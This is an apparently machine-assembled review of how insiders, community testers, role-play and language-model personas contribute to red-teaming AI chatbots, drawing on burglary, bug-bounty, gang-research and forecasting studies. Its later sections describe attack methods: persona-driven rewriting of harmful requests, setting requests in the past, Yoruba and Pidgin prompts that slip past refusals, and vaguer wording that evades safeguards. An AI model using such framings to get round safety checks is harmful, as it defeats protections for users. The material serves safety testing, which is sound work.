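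In a second experiment, Logie and colleagues compared juvenile burglars with young offenders who had never broken into a house. The burglars remembered the houses' features better, so that skill seems to come at least partly from burglary itself. In *Burglary Expertise*, Roth and Trecki (2017) showed photographs of homes to both kinds of offender and found less of a difference. Similar factors influenced the two groups' choices, and the burglars showed only "hints of expertise". Roth and Trecki also note that researchers had almost never compared burglars with other offenders. Many studies compare them with students or householders, who differ from burglars in far more than their experience of burglary.

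Practice at committing an offence also makes a difference. *Study reveals older burglars outperform younger counterparts in virtual burglaries* (2023), a *Phys.org* summary of University of Portsmouth research, reports that 32 convicted burglars over 21 searched more efficiently than 36 younger ones and chose what to steal more skilfully. All 68 would count as insiders if having committed burglary were the only test. Similarly, somebody who joined a troll forum last month has inside access but may have little skill.

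A company should therefore prefer people with long experience of the particular group it is worried about. If it can't find any, experienced members of a neighbouring group may have some of the same knowledge, though none of the experiments suggests they would have all of it.

### Outside hackers and in-house testers

Software companies have far larger records of who finds which security flaws. Many pay outside hackers, or bug hunters, for each new flaw they report. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed 25,358 reports about Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 about Firefox. Outsiders made about 48 percent of the Chromium reports and 30 percent of the Firefox reports.

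Outsiders and staff reported significantly different mixes of flaws in both browsers. In Chromium, staff most often reported programs reading or writing outside their allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported programs using memory they had already released. Outsiders' reports were also more likely to concern the finished versions that the public uses. In Chromium, 79 percent of their reports did, compared with 50 percent of the staff's.

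Atefi and colleagues conclude that outside hunters complement the in-house teams. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that outsiders can see things that staff can't. Staff work on unfinished versions and can remove many flaws before outsiders start looking. Two equally skilled groups would report different flaws if one of them searched earlier or in different parts of the program. Companies also rarely pay for a flaw that someone else has already reported, so hunters have a reason to avoid places where others are looking. And with thousands of reports, even small differences can be statistically significant.

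The comparison with real attackers is more relevant to inside knowledge of adversaries, because many bug hunters may be generic testers. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. These were more severe on average than the flaws hunters reported. All the exploited Chromium flaws and 89 percent of the exploited Firefox flaws affected finished versions, compared with 58 percent of hunters' reports. Hunters relatively rarely reported flaws in XPConnect, the Firefox component that attackers exploited most often.

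So people who attack software for a bounty don't look in quite the same places as criminals do. An outsider could explain some of the difference, since criminals have little use for a flaw in a version that hardly anyone runs. The numbers are also small, as Atefi and colleagues acknowledge, and they include only detected attacks, so the most skilful attackers may be missing.

A company could act on these results without recruiting criminals. Atefi and colleagues suggest paying bug hunters more for the kinds of flaw that attackers use. An AI company could similarly reward testers for failures that resemble recorded abuse, though this would draw attention away from attacks without precedent.

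### Reading a gang's tweets

Judging a house or a browser is very different from judging a message board, where part of the problem is understanding what people mean. Former extremists seem the obvious people to study, but prevention programmes employ them mostly as mentors and speakers. Their success in those roles depends on whether an audience listens to them, so it provides little evidence of whether they spot threats that others miss. Research on gang violence in Chicago is more relevant because people with local knowledge interpreted real posts.

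*Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (2018) describes a project that hired young people formerly involved in gangs. They explained the context of tweets to researchers building software to analyse them, because algorithms couldn't interpret what was happening offline. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) describes a related experiment that compared two local experts with two social work students. One expert was a community member and the other an outreach worker at a violence prevention organisation; the paper does not specify whether either had belonged to a gang. All four people labelled the same 1,851 tweets that included images for signs of aggression, loss and substance use.

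Interviews with the experts about some of the disagreements showed what they had recognised:

- A handmade card was of a kind that people make in prison and send home, so one expert labelled the post as loss.
- A queue outside a house suggested to both experts that somebody was selling drugs there.
- The faces in a drawing were all local rappers who had been killed.
- A gang's hand sign shows allegiance when somebody "throws it up" and disrespect when they "throw it down".

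A clever outsider could study the drawing for an hour without learning who the rappers were, whereas anyone might have found the hidden jewellery by opening the right drawer. If a threat depends on knowing a particular person or sign, adding more generic testers may not help at all.

The experts' knowledge sometimes made posts look less dangerous. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) reports that students read a raised middle finger as aggressive, while the local experts considered it neutral. For a company, an insider who can explain that an alarming phrase is an old joke may be as useful as one who recognises a threat, because each false alarm takes up time that engineers could spend on a real failure.

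Inside knowledge made the most difference to judgements of aggression. The two experts' labels for aggression had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.23 for the two students, so outsiders apparently need a lot of help to recognise a threat. They apparently need little help to recognise grief, since the students agreed with each other about loss more than the experts did (0.82 against 0.66), and the two groups' labels for loss matched closely (0.84).

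However, people can agree on a label that is wrong, and Patton and colleagues had no independent record of what the people who posted the tweets meant. The experts labelled the whole collection in about 48 hours on average, and admitted that they had sometimes chosen the wrong label by accident. With two people in each group, one unusual student could account for much of the difference.

Insiders can pass on some of this knowledge. The students' training had included an overview of local gangs and their rivalries, based partly on what the experts knew. In *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), local young people answered social work researchers' questions about slang. Pairs of annotators then agreed almost perfectly on which tweets were aggressive, with a kappa of 0.94. Those were different tweets, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the students'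 low correlation. Still, the high agreement suggests a company may not need an insider in every test session if one is available to explain the language.

### Choosing insiders and getting them to tell the truth

Proof that someone belonged to an adversary group is a poor guide to their expertise. Of the 56 burglars whom Nee and colleagues accepted as experts, 17 had no burglary convictions. Meenaghan, Nee and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise, Emotion and Specialization in the Development of Persistent Burglary*, recruited only prisoners with burglary convictions, then excluded 16 because they had committed only a few burglaries and been caught for them. A company that accepted anyone with a banned forum account might likewise hire people with little experience and miss a veteran who had never been banned.

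The people researchers can reach may also differ from the adversaries they want to understand. Critics of prison studies argue that prisoners are failed criminals, since the police caught them. Nee and colleagues reply that many burglars are in prison for other offences, and that studies of active and imprisoned burglars have reached very similar conclusions. They also point out that researchers often find active burglars through other burglars, so a whole sample may come from a single network. A company that asked one former troll to bring friends would have the same problem. Its testers might all know one board's habits in detail but know nothing about the board where the next attack starts.

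Burglars' knowledge seems to stay useful for a long time. Those in the virtual street had spent about seven months in prison on average, and the back doors and hidden approaches that attracted them had also attracted burglars in the 1980s. Online slang changes much faster. If, for illustration, a fifth of a group's coded terms were replaced every six months, somebody who left two years ago would know only about 41 percent of the terms now in use, and might not realise how much had changed. Their knowledge of what the group finds funny, or how it treats newcomers, could stay accurate for longer.

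Insiders may also have reasons to mislead. A former member may exaggerate their past to get the job, or protect old friends. Atefi and colleagues note that even somebody who reports a flaw to a bounty programme might also exploit it. Nee and colleagues reduced the incentive to exaggerate by telling prisoners that they wanted people with and without burglary experience. They asked about that experience only after the virtual burglary. A company could do the same by advertising for testers of all backgrounds at the same rate of pay, and asking about those backgrounds only after the first session.

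Even an honest expert may be unable to explain what they do. Meenaghan and colleagues argue that with practice, burglars' decisions become partly automatic and unconscious. Burglars in earlier research described "half-looking" for targets on their way home. The Portsmouth researchers therefore had people talk while carrying out a virtual burglary, instead of relying on interviews about old ones. But most of the burglars in the experiment by Snook and colleagues correctly named the cue that had most influenced their decisions. Their comments on each house were also a better guide to how they had decided than their later ratings of a list of cues. A company will therefore probably learn more by letting a former troll use the chatbot and recording what they try and what they say than by sending them a questionnaire.

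### What carries over to online groups

The burglary experiments support the idea that members of an online group would quickly recognise which targets and features will attract the group. But Tay's repeat function was invisible until someone tried it, unlike a side gate, which a burglar can see from the pavement. Insiders should therefore have the greatest advantage when the company shows them a full list of features and asks which ones they would abuse.

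The case for using insiders to interpret slang and symbols is stronger, because the Chicago studies used real posts from the community being studied. But those studies examined what people meant and didn't test whether a machine would respond badly, so a tester who knows a coded insult still has to find out whether the chatbot will repeat it.

This work has not tested what insiders know about how online groups coordinate. Nee and colleagues cite evidence that about half of all burglaries involve more than one person, but every participant in their virtual street worked alone. The Chicago annotators judged individual tweets, and the software records contain individual flaws. None of the work asked insiders to predict how fast a trick would spread, who would copy it, or whether thousands of people would turn up without anybody organising them. After Tay, companies would most like an insider's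 advice on these questions, but an insider who had only ever joined in after others might know little about how such group activity starts.

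## Can ordinary testers or AI personas imitate a real adversary?

Recruiting former trolls is slow, and a company then has to check their stories. Telling existing testers to think like a troll, or having a language model pretend to be one, would be much easier. Both shortcuts assume that a person or a model can predict from a description how an adversary will behave. Forecasting researchers have tested this assumption on people, using real conflicts with known outcomes.

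### Standing in the other side's shoes

In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) gave people descriptions of nine real conflicts and asked them to consider how each party would see the situation before predicting what it would decide, a method they called "role thinking". A group of 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, made 101 forecasts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour made 107. The naval students were right 31 percent of the time and the second-year students 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for random guessing.

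Earlier studies had tested another method, simulated interaction, on the same conflicts. *Role Thinking* (2014), an unsigned blog post about the research, describes the procedure. Each participant read only their own role, put on a name badge and stayed in character while meeting the other parties to reach a decision. The researchers took that decision as the forecast. These groups of novices were right 60 percent of the time, and they beat the role thinkers on all nine conflicts.

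*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compares forecasts for eight conflicts from simulated interaction, from students using unaided judgement, and from experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. The figures are percentages of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
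|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarket chain | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
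| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Before seeing any results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts guessed that the game theorists would be right half the time and the role-players 40 percent of the time. More experienced game theorists did no better than newer ones. The most common decision in the simulations was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, so running several sessions and taking the most frequent result worked better than relying on a single session.

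### Why acting it out might help

Someone who forecasts a conflict only by thinking about it has to guess each reply in turn. A forecaster with an 80 percent chance of guessing each move correctly has about a 33 percent chance of guessing five in a row. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, argues that a role play avoids this problem because a person playing the other side replies, so nobody has to guess the reply.

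He also tested whether knowing the roles was enough. He gave 48 pairs of people descriptions of the roles and asked them to discuss two of the conflicts from the decision makers' point of view and predict the outcomes. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who were told nothing about the roles, which suggests that the benefit came from the interaction.

Discussion within one side can also affect its decisions. In another of Armstrong's cases, a US regulator recommended that a drug company withdraw a product, based on a 20-year study. Groups of seven played the company's board in 83 sessions, and none withdrew the drug. In 76 percent of the sessions, the board chose to keep selling it and fight the regulator, as the real company did. Yet when Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, only 2 percent chose that option. Other researchers asked 44 people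 to act as a board member and send in a vote for a meeting they could not attend. Of these, 39 percent voted to withdraw the drug, but when participants in that study met as boards, none of the boards withdrew it.

If trolls behave like the board members, a tester working alone may reject a stunt as too nasty or too stupid, yet encourage others to try it when working in a group of six. But the board had a company to protect, and a forum full of strangers may influence people differently.

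### Was the comparison fair?

The first large comparison was *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002). Across six conflicts, role-players correctly forecast decisions 64 percent of the time, game theorists 37 percent and students using their own judgement 28 percent. Armstrong (2002) examined the study for bias in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* and concluded that the design had favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and wanted their subject to look good. Many of the role-players were students taking part in class, and some may not have taken the exercise seriously.

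Armstrong also considered two biases that might have favoured role playing. The first was that researchers might have picked conflicts with surprising outcomes, which would make ordinary judgement look bad. He reasoned that role playing would then have a larger advantage on the conflicts that people found hard to judge. It reduced errors by 50 percent on the three hardest conflicts and 48 percent on the three easiest, so he saw no sign of this bias. The second was that participants might have behaved as the researchers hoped. He thought this unlikely, citing a review which found that people in experiments care more about looking good than about helping the experimenter.

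Armstrong was not an independent judge. Four of the six conflicts, including the drug case, came from his own research. With the editor's permission, he had also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with any substantive concerns from reviewers. Armstrong recalculated the results without the drug case because it involved no contact between opposing parties. It was the only conflict where game theorists had beaten the role-players, and leaving it out lowered the game theorists' average from 37 to 28 percent.

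His check for surprising conflicts isn't conclusive either, because it compares the chosen conflicts only with each other. The table leaves out the drug case, but the other three conflicts from Armstrong's research are the first three in the table. The students did worse than chance on all three, and simulated interaction beat their judgement by an average of about 44 percentage points. On the remaining five conflicts, it beat their judgement by about 23 points. Surprising outcomes may therefore have inflated the overall figure, though Armstrong published his forecast of the football strike before it happened, and a lead of 23 points would still be large.

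Two commentaries on the 2002 study, by Erev and colleagues and by Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002) that these concerns did not threaten his conclusion. He then added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict. On these, the game theorists' average accuracy rose to 39 percent, but simulated interaction reached 63 percent.

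*Role Thinking* points out that in the 2011 study the role thinkers worked as individuals, whereas the role-players made group decisions, so some of the gap could be due to working in a group. The results from the 48 pairs partly address this concern, because the pairs discussed the roles together and still did no better. But they covered only two conflicts, and the 60 percent figure comes from earlier experiments with other participants. In 2005 Green found no comparison of these methods by anyone except himself and Armstrong. The evidence that role thinking adds little is fairly consistent, but the size of the benefit from interaction is less certain.

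### A live exercise for a red team

For a chatbot company, the natural equivalent is a live exercise. For example, four testers could play trolls who share a private chat, two could play moderators who can change the filters, and four could play ordinary users who decide what to repost. The company could watch whether one troll's trick spreads to the others, whether they give up when a moderator blocks it, and whether the ordinary users' reactions encourage them, none of which a lone tester can show, however well they imitate a troll.

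Applying these results to red teaming is an extrapolation, because the role-players predicted which of a few listed decisions a party would make, while a red team has to find failures that nobody has listed. Most of the lists were also drawn up after the conflicts had ended, so those lists included the correct answer. Armstrong suggests that role-players without a list might identify outcomes that experts hadn't considered, but he reports no test of this.

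Another difficulty is that role playing works best with two parties, while an attack like the one on Tay involves thousands of strangers, some of whom join only because they have seen the first screenshots. Armstrong's only example with many parties is the mock convention that Washington and Lee University has long held to predict whom a US political party will nominate for president. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the convention was right eight times, no more often than the polls. Four colleagues in a private chat may show how a small clique coordinates, but they can't show how fast a joke will spread through a large message board.

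Live exercises also require many testers. In Green's 2002 study, 933 people produced 158 role-play forecasts, about six people per forecast, while 290 people without roles produced 207 forecasts. Ten testers could spend an afternoon on one exercise or on ten separate searches. The separate searches would probably find more ordinary flaws, so a live exercise makes most sense for questions about how people respond to each other.

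The company might not need former trolls for the role. Armstrong found little evidence that it matters much who plays each role. For example, a review of political role plays reported similar results from experts and novices. But the roles in these studies were managers, nurses and artists, and a student can understand why a nurse wants more pay without knowing any slang. A student who has never seen /pol/ might imitate a troll from a film instead of a real one.

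Somebody also has to write the roles. Armstrong advises describing the situation in about a page that covers the parties' goals and history, and letting participants read their roles before the description. He suggests about ten sessions, five with each of two descriptions, to see whether the wording changes the outcome. A former troll could write one of those descriptions in an afternoon, and every later session could use it. That would take much less of the insider's time than attending all ten sessions, though nobody in these studies tried it.

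### Personas written by a language model

A language model can take on hundreds of roles in an hour. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving a model such roles improves automated red teaming. They started from RainbowPlus, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a set of harmful requests, each time combining a category of risk with a style of attack. They added a short description of a person, called a persona, and told the model to rewrite each request as that person would.

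The researchers wrote four of the personas themselves. Two of these, a political strategist and a historical revisionist, were experts with a motive and relevant skills. The other two, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, were ordinary users described by details such as age, religion and wealth. In other runs, the model invented a new persona for each request, compared it with the current one, and kept whichever fitted the request better. GPT-4o rewrote the requests, answered them and judged whether the answers were unsafe. Each version of the method ran for 200 rounds of ten prompts.

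*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, all much weaker than today's best. The table gives the attack success rate and a diversity score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Method | Success, GPT-4o (2025) | Diversity (2025) | Success, six models (2026) | Diversity (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
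| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| With political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| With historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| With stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| With yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| With invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| With invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

Expert personas raised the success rate in both experiments. The two fixed ordinary-user personas had a small advantage on GPT-4o that disappeared across the six models. Invented experts gave the best combination of more successes and slightly more varied wording. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes an attack more likely to work, while details of someone's daily life mainly change the attack's vocabulary and setting.

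Neither the success rate nor the diversity score measures coverage. The diversity score compares words, so two prompts can score as very different while exposing the same flaw. In the 2025 experiment, invented experts doubled the overall success rate, but the share of rounds with at least one success rose only from 44 to 47 percent. Successful rounds went from about two or three successes each to about five. The historical revisionist persona had at least one success in 78 percent of rounds, but it worked largely by setting requests in the past, already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles. Its success may owe more to this well-known trick than to any insight into how revisionists think.

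Using a model as the judge creates another blind spot. Deng and colleagues warn that these judges may be unreliable on subjective matters such as bias against marginalised groups. The gang researchers in Chicago needed local people to explain what a hand sign or drawing meant. If a persona got a chatbot to repeat a coded insult that the judge didn't recognise, the system would record the answer as safe.

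### How close are the personas to real people?

Deng and colleagues write that personas are "still far from capturing actual, diverse human expertise and lived experience" and can be fairly stereotypical. They did not design the method to reproduce what human testers with the personas' backgrounds would do. In the experiment, a language model portrayed the stay-at-home mother based on a description by researchers.

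The 2026 paper adds a study with 11 people who test AI systems for a living. They first rewrote prompts by hand, then used risk categories in the style of RainbowPlus, and finally wrote their own personas and edited what the model produced. All of them were surprised by some of the prompts their own personas produced, and several used them for ideas. But one participant observed that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it speaking. That is a serious fault in a replacement for insiders, though it matters much less when the aim is to give a tired tester something new to try.

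Editing the model's prompts seemed to matter more than the number of personas. Participants who made more edits had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Both figures are very uncertain because the study had only 11 participants, recruited through the researchers' contacts. Everyone also did the three tasks in the same order, so practice could explain some of their success with personas.

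Writing about somebody else also made testers bolder. Those who wrote a persona in the first person were more reluctant to push towards harmful content, and one said that writing "I" had "felt too close and I kept pulling back". A fictional attacker could therefore help ordinary testers even if it is a poor likeness of a real one, just as a premortem gives people permission to criticise. But Deng and colleagues note that the more distance a tester has from the character, the less the prompts may resemble what real users write.

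Neither paper compared its personas with real members of the groups they represent. A company could make that comparison by giving the same chatbot to regulars of a troll forum and to a model playing such regulars, allowing both the same number of attempts, and having people who know the forum judge the results. The overlap between the failures found by the regulars and those found by the model would show how much of the regulars' contribution the model could replace. A high success rate for the personas would not show this, since they might be succeeding with tricks that no troll uses.

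Deng and colleagues recommend that when the stakes are high, someone with standing in the community should review a persona or help write it. They also advise describing a person's circumstances and experiences instead of their group's supposed traits, which should reduce stereotyping. A troll persona, for example, might specify what the person finds funny, whom they want to impress and what would make them lose interest. A former troll could supply those details, but a model asked to invent them may just repeat what outsiders have written about trolls.

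## Have expert, community and public red teams found different failures in AI systems?

No published study appears to have fairly compared the failures that two groups, such as troll forum regulars and ordinary testers, find in the same AI system when given the same instructions and number of hours. Researchers have worked with doctors, students in African and Indian cities, native speakers of Yoruba, and people targeted by a stereotype. Some of these testers noticed harms that outsiders would probably miss, but they often had different tasks or more training than the people they might be compared with.

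Community testers seem to find different failures from other red teams and to be better at recognising which failures are harmful. There is little evidence that they find more failures in the same amount of time.

### Who has tested AI systems so far?

Feffer and colleagues found 38 exercises with human testers, and an appendix to their review sorts 15 of them by the testers' expertise. Nine used experts in a subject such as medicine, finance or biological threats. Four used experienced red teamers, two used crowdworkers, and one was open to the public. (These add up to 16 because one exercise used both kinds of expert.)

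The appendix has no category for people who have belonged to a hostile group or studied one, and it lists no exercise by specialists in extremism. The work on biological threats is the closest in subject, but "domain expert" could mean a microbiologist who has never studied terrorists or an analyst who has followed them for years. The review also covers only public reports, so it would miss any former members or extremism specialists that companies may have worked with privately.

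Medicine is one of the most common subjects. In 2025, Balazadeh and colleagues described a healthcare exercise with 12 groups of three to five testers. A doctor is much better able than a crowdworker to recognize that a confident answer about a drug is dangerous. But an exercise with only medical experts can't show how many of the same failures crowdworkers would have found.

Comparing findings from separate exercises, such as the doctors' and those of Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, would probably mislead because the groups were given different kinds of task. The appendix records the scope of eight of the nine exercises with subject experts, and seven of those eight concentrated on specific categories of harm. Both crowdworker exercises were open-ended, and Anthropic's told people to make the AI "behave badly". If the doctors reported dangerous advice and the crowdworkers reported insults,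 the difference in their tasks could explain this as well as the difference in their knowledge.

### Local testers and an online crowd

The closest study to a direct comparison is *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), which tested programs that generate images from text. The researchers worked with four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. They avoided India's largest cities and the two African capitals because testers there would be more like those that companies already reach. 524 people submitted prompts that had produced harmful images.

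The researchers compared these prompts with those from Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge that anyone could enter. They modelled their software on the challenge's to make the comparison easier. A tester typed a prompt, saw 12 images from several image generators, reported any harmful image and explained what was wrong with it. The last column below gives the number of different prompts per person.

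| Group | People | Different prompts | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online challenge | 104 | 2,396 | 23 |
| Ghana | 81 | 4,977 | 61 |
| Nigeria | 183 | 4,805 | 26 |
| Karnataka | 140 | 5,547 | 40 |
| Punjab | 120 | 5,286 | 44 |
| All local testers | 524 | 20,553 | 39 |

The local testers submitted more prompts each, but this is weak evidence of their ability. Each university had agreed to produce 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks, and all four ended up close to that number. Testers in Ghana submitted more than twice as many prompts each as those in Nigeria, mainly because fewer people shared the same target. The two Indian universities set weekly quotas, while the African ones paid for each prompt, and both arrangements encourage people to keep submitting prompts after they have run out of good ideas.

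There is better evidence that the local testers found different failures. Their prompts covered a wider range of cultures and languages than those from the online challenge. Some themes, including violence and sexual content, appeared in all four places, while others, such as religion in India, were specific to one region or country. Rastogi and colleagues also identified harms that existing safety categories leave out, such as images that break religious norms, ignore local customs or contain ominous symbols.

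For example, some Nigerian participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because people in Nigeria associate cats with witchcraft. A tester from elsewhere could have generated the same picture without noticing a problem. As with the drawing of dead rappers in Chicago, the local testers' advantage was knowing what the picture meant.

The four groups almost never submitted the same prompt. Their separate totals add up to 20,615, only 62 more than the 20,553 different prompts in the whole collection. Different prompts can expose the same failure, so this doesn't measure how many failures the groups shared. Someone would have to sort the prompts into distinct failures before using the overlap to estimate coverage.

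The local testers also received a lot of help. They attended workshops on AI safety and practised writing prompts based on local metaphors and symbols. University staff gave them feedback every day. Each week the researchers met those staff and encouraged testers to draw on their own lives, surroundings and everyday language. Once a month the researchers circulated unusually original prompts as examples to follow and repetitive ones as examples to avoid.

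The researchers asked for cultural variety and rewarded it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being local from the effect of 12 weeks of guidance. Some of the variety they found would probably have appeared without the coaching, and an outsider would not have known about the cats even with it. Separating the two effects would take a third group, either local people without the coaching or online volunteers with it.

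### What native speakers can judge

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put the same 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language judged a sample of 2,160 answers, and a third person settled their disagreements. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer, and the percentage of Yoruba requests that the model appeared to understand.

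| Model | English | Yoruba | Pidgin | Yoruba understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60 | 25 | 48 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 6 | 12 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 41 | 23 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 11 | 46 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13 | 1 | 28 | 8 |
| Average | 26 | 19 | 31 | 40 |

On average, the models gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English, but the native speakers could see that several models hadn't understood the question. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the request word for word, and Aya 101 gave stock phrases that had nothing to do with it. A company that looked only at attack success rates might miss this and conclude that Yoruba speakers were safer. Qwen3's 1 percent attack success rate therefore doesn't show that it is safe, and a later version that understood Yoruba better could be much more dangerous.

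Attacks succeeded more often in Pidgin than in English for four of the six models, but in Yoruba for only two, although the paper's summary reports an increase for most models in the Nigerian languages. The most worrying case is GPT-4o mini, which refused 47 percent of the English requests and 1 percent of the Yoruba ones, and its rate of harmful answers more than doubled.

The annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood 50 percent of the English requests and 72 percent of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. They may have counted some of its many English refusals as failures to understand. If so, they did it inconsistently, because Gemini refused even more English requests and they judged that it understood 98 percent.

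The Nigerian researchers also looked for harms that earlier collections of test prompts had missed. They adapted 172 of their 400 requests from English collections and wrote the other 228 themselves, on subjects such as political rumours and stereotypes about Nigerian ethnic groups. In Pidgin, models did worst on cultural stereotypes, giving harmful answers to 44 percent of those requests, compared with 27 percent for dangerous instructions. The main results combine new and adapted requests, so they don't show how much the new ones added.

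The study can't measure how much better native speakers are at judging the answers, because nobody without a knowledge of Yoruba judged the same ones. That comparison is hardly needed for a language that a tester can't read at all. It is harder to tell whether insiders judge severity better when outsiders can read every word, as with trolls who write in English. The annotators in this study marked each answer only as harmful or not, so an ethnic insult counted as much as usable instructions for violence.

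An earlier project, the Amplify Initiative, shows that community experts can be recruited in large numbers. Anyanwu and colleagues report that 155 experts wrote 8,091 adversarial questions in seven languages, or about 52 each. But the project aimed to collect questions, not to test models' answers.

### Testers who are the targets of abuse

People who have been targets of a stereotype may recognise it in forms that others overlook. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and Jo (2026) worked with 20 South Koreans who face prejudice because they did not attend a prestigious university. The participants tried to make language models express that prejudice. All 20 were targets of the stereotype, so the study doesn't show what graduates of prestigious universities would have found.

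People targeted by a hostile group also know different things from its former members. Someone who has been insulted for years may know exactly which words hurt, but not how the group chooses victims or passes on new tricks. A company worried about an organised campaign would want both kinds of knowledge, but the targets' knowledge might be enough if its concern is unprompted prejudice in ordinary answers.

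The work can be distressing for people who know the harm from experience. The participants in South Korea gained a sense of agency from helping to protect others, but Kim and colleagues stress that testers' well-being must be safeguarded. In Punjab, Rastogi and colleagues budgeted for a counsellor, and about 39 percent of the students used the service. A company that recruits community testers should also budget for counselling, and former members of a violent or abusive group may need support too.

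### How much do instructions change the result?

Differences in instructions make all these comparisons harder, and Feffer and colleagues measured how much those differences can matter. They started with five sets of instructions given to human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the security company Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute, and KAIST, the South Korean university behind the study of stereotypes.

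A language model rewrote each of the five sets of instructions to target three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The kinds were harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making a particular poison.

The same AI attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, then followed each version, writing 100 attacks for each and refining them automatically. The researchers ran the attacks against five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 were usable after technical failures. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each answer on a ten-point scale, and the researchers counted a rating of six or more as a success. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

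| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Narrower | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Physical | 14.6 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Psychological | 20.7 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| All three | 18.3 | 16.1 | 17.3 |

Overall, the attacker did best with a broad instruction and worst with one of medium breadth. Success rose again with the most specific instruction, but only for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell as the instruction became narrower, so no single level of detail was best for all three.

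The effect also depended on the model under attack. With GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, naming loss of life instead of physical harm in general cut the attack success rate from 13.9 to 5.1 percent. Feffer and colleagues think that explicit requests about severe harm triggered the model's safeguards, while vaguer ones got past them. With Mistral-7B, an old and small model, narrowing the instruction on autonomy cut the rate from 23.8 to 9.7 percent. In that case, the more likely explanation is that the attacker had fewer things to try.

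Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7 percent, compared with 14.4 percent without them) and less often when they included definitions of harm (15.1 percent, compared with 18.7 percent without them). Short and long instructions both led to more successful attacks than medium-length ones.

These last results are less certain than those on the kind and breadth of harm, which the researchers varied deliberately. The five original sets of instructions differed in many ways besides whether they included examples, so Anthropic's or Gray Swan's might have worked better or worse for another reason.

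Feffer and colleagues also found that the odds of success typically shifted about 1.24-fold with the kind of harm and 1.31-fold with the target model. These effects are modest. About 17 percent of attacks in this experiment succeeded, and shifts of this size would raise that to about 20 and 21 percent, respectively. The estimates also rest on only three kinds of harm and five models. All the factors together explained about 10 percent of the variation in whether an attack succeeded.

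The researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target. It was a stronger attacker and harder to attack, but the instructions had the same main effects.

### Why teams need the same instructions

Two equally good teams can get different results if a company briefs them differently. For example, a company might give former trolls instructions with worked examples, because they are new to testing, and give its regular staff instructions without examples. If people responded to the examples as the AI attacker did, 1,000 attempts by each team would produce about 217 harmful outputs from the trolls and 144 from the staff. The company would attribute the 73 extra outputs to the trolls' inside knowledge, even though they came from the examples.

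The mistake could also make outsiders look less useful than they are. A company might give them a long policy document with formal definitions but give its own staff a single sentence. The definitions might then discourage the outsiders from trying anything unusual.

No people took part in the experiment, so these numbers may not apply to human testers. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may make a language model refuse. A person who has agreed to attack a chatbot is less likely to refuse. People also get bored, misread instructions or ignore them to do something more interesting. Design research cited in the paper suggests that experts interpret and question a task's framing differently from novices, so the same wording could affect insiders and ordinary testers differently.

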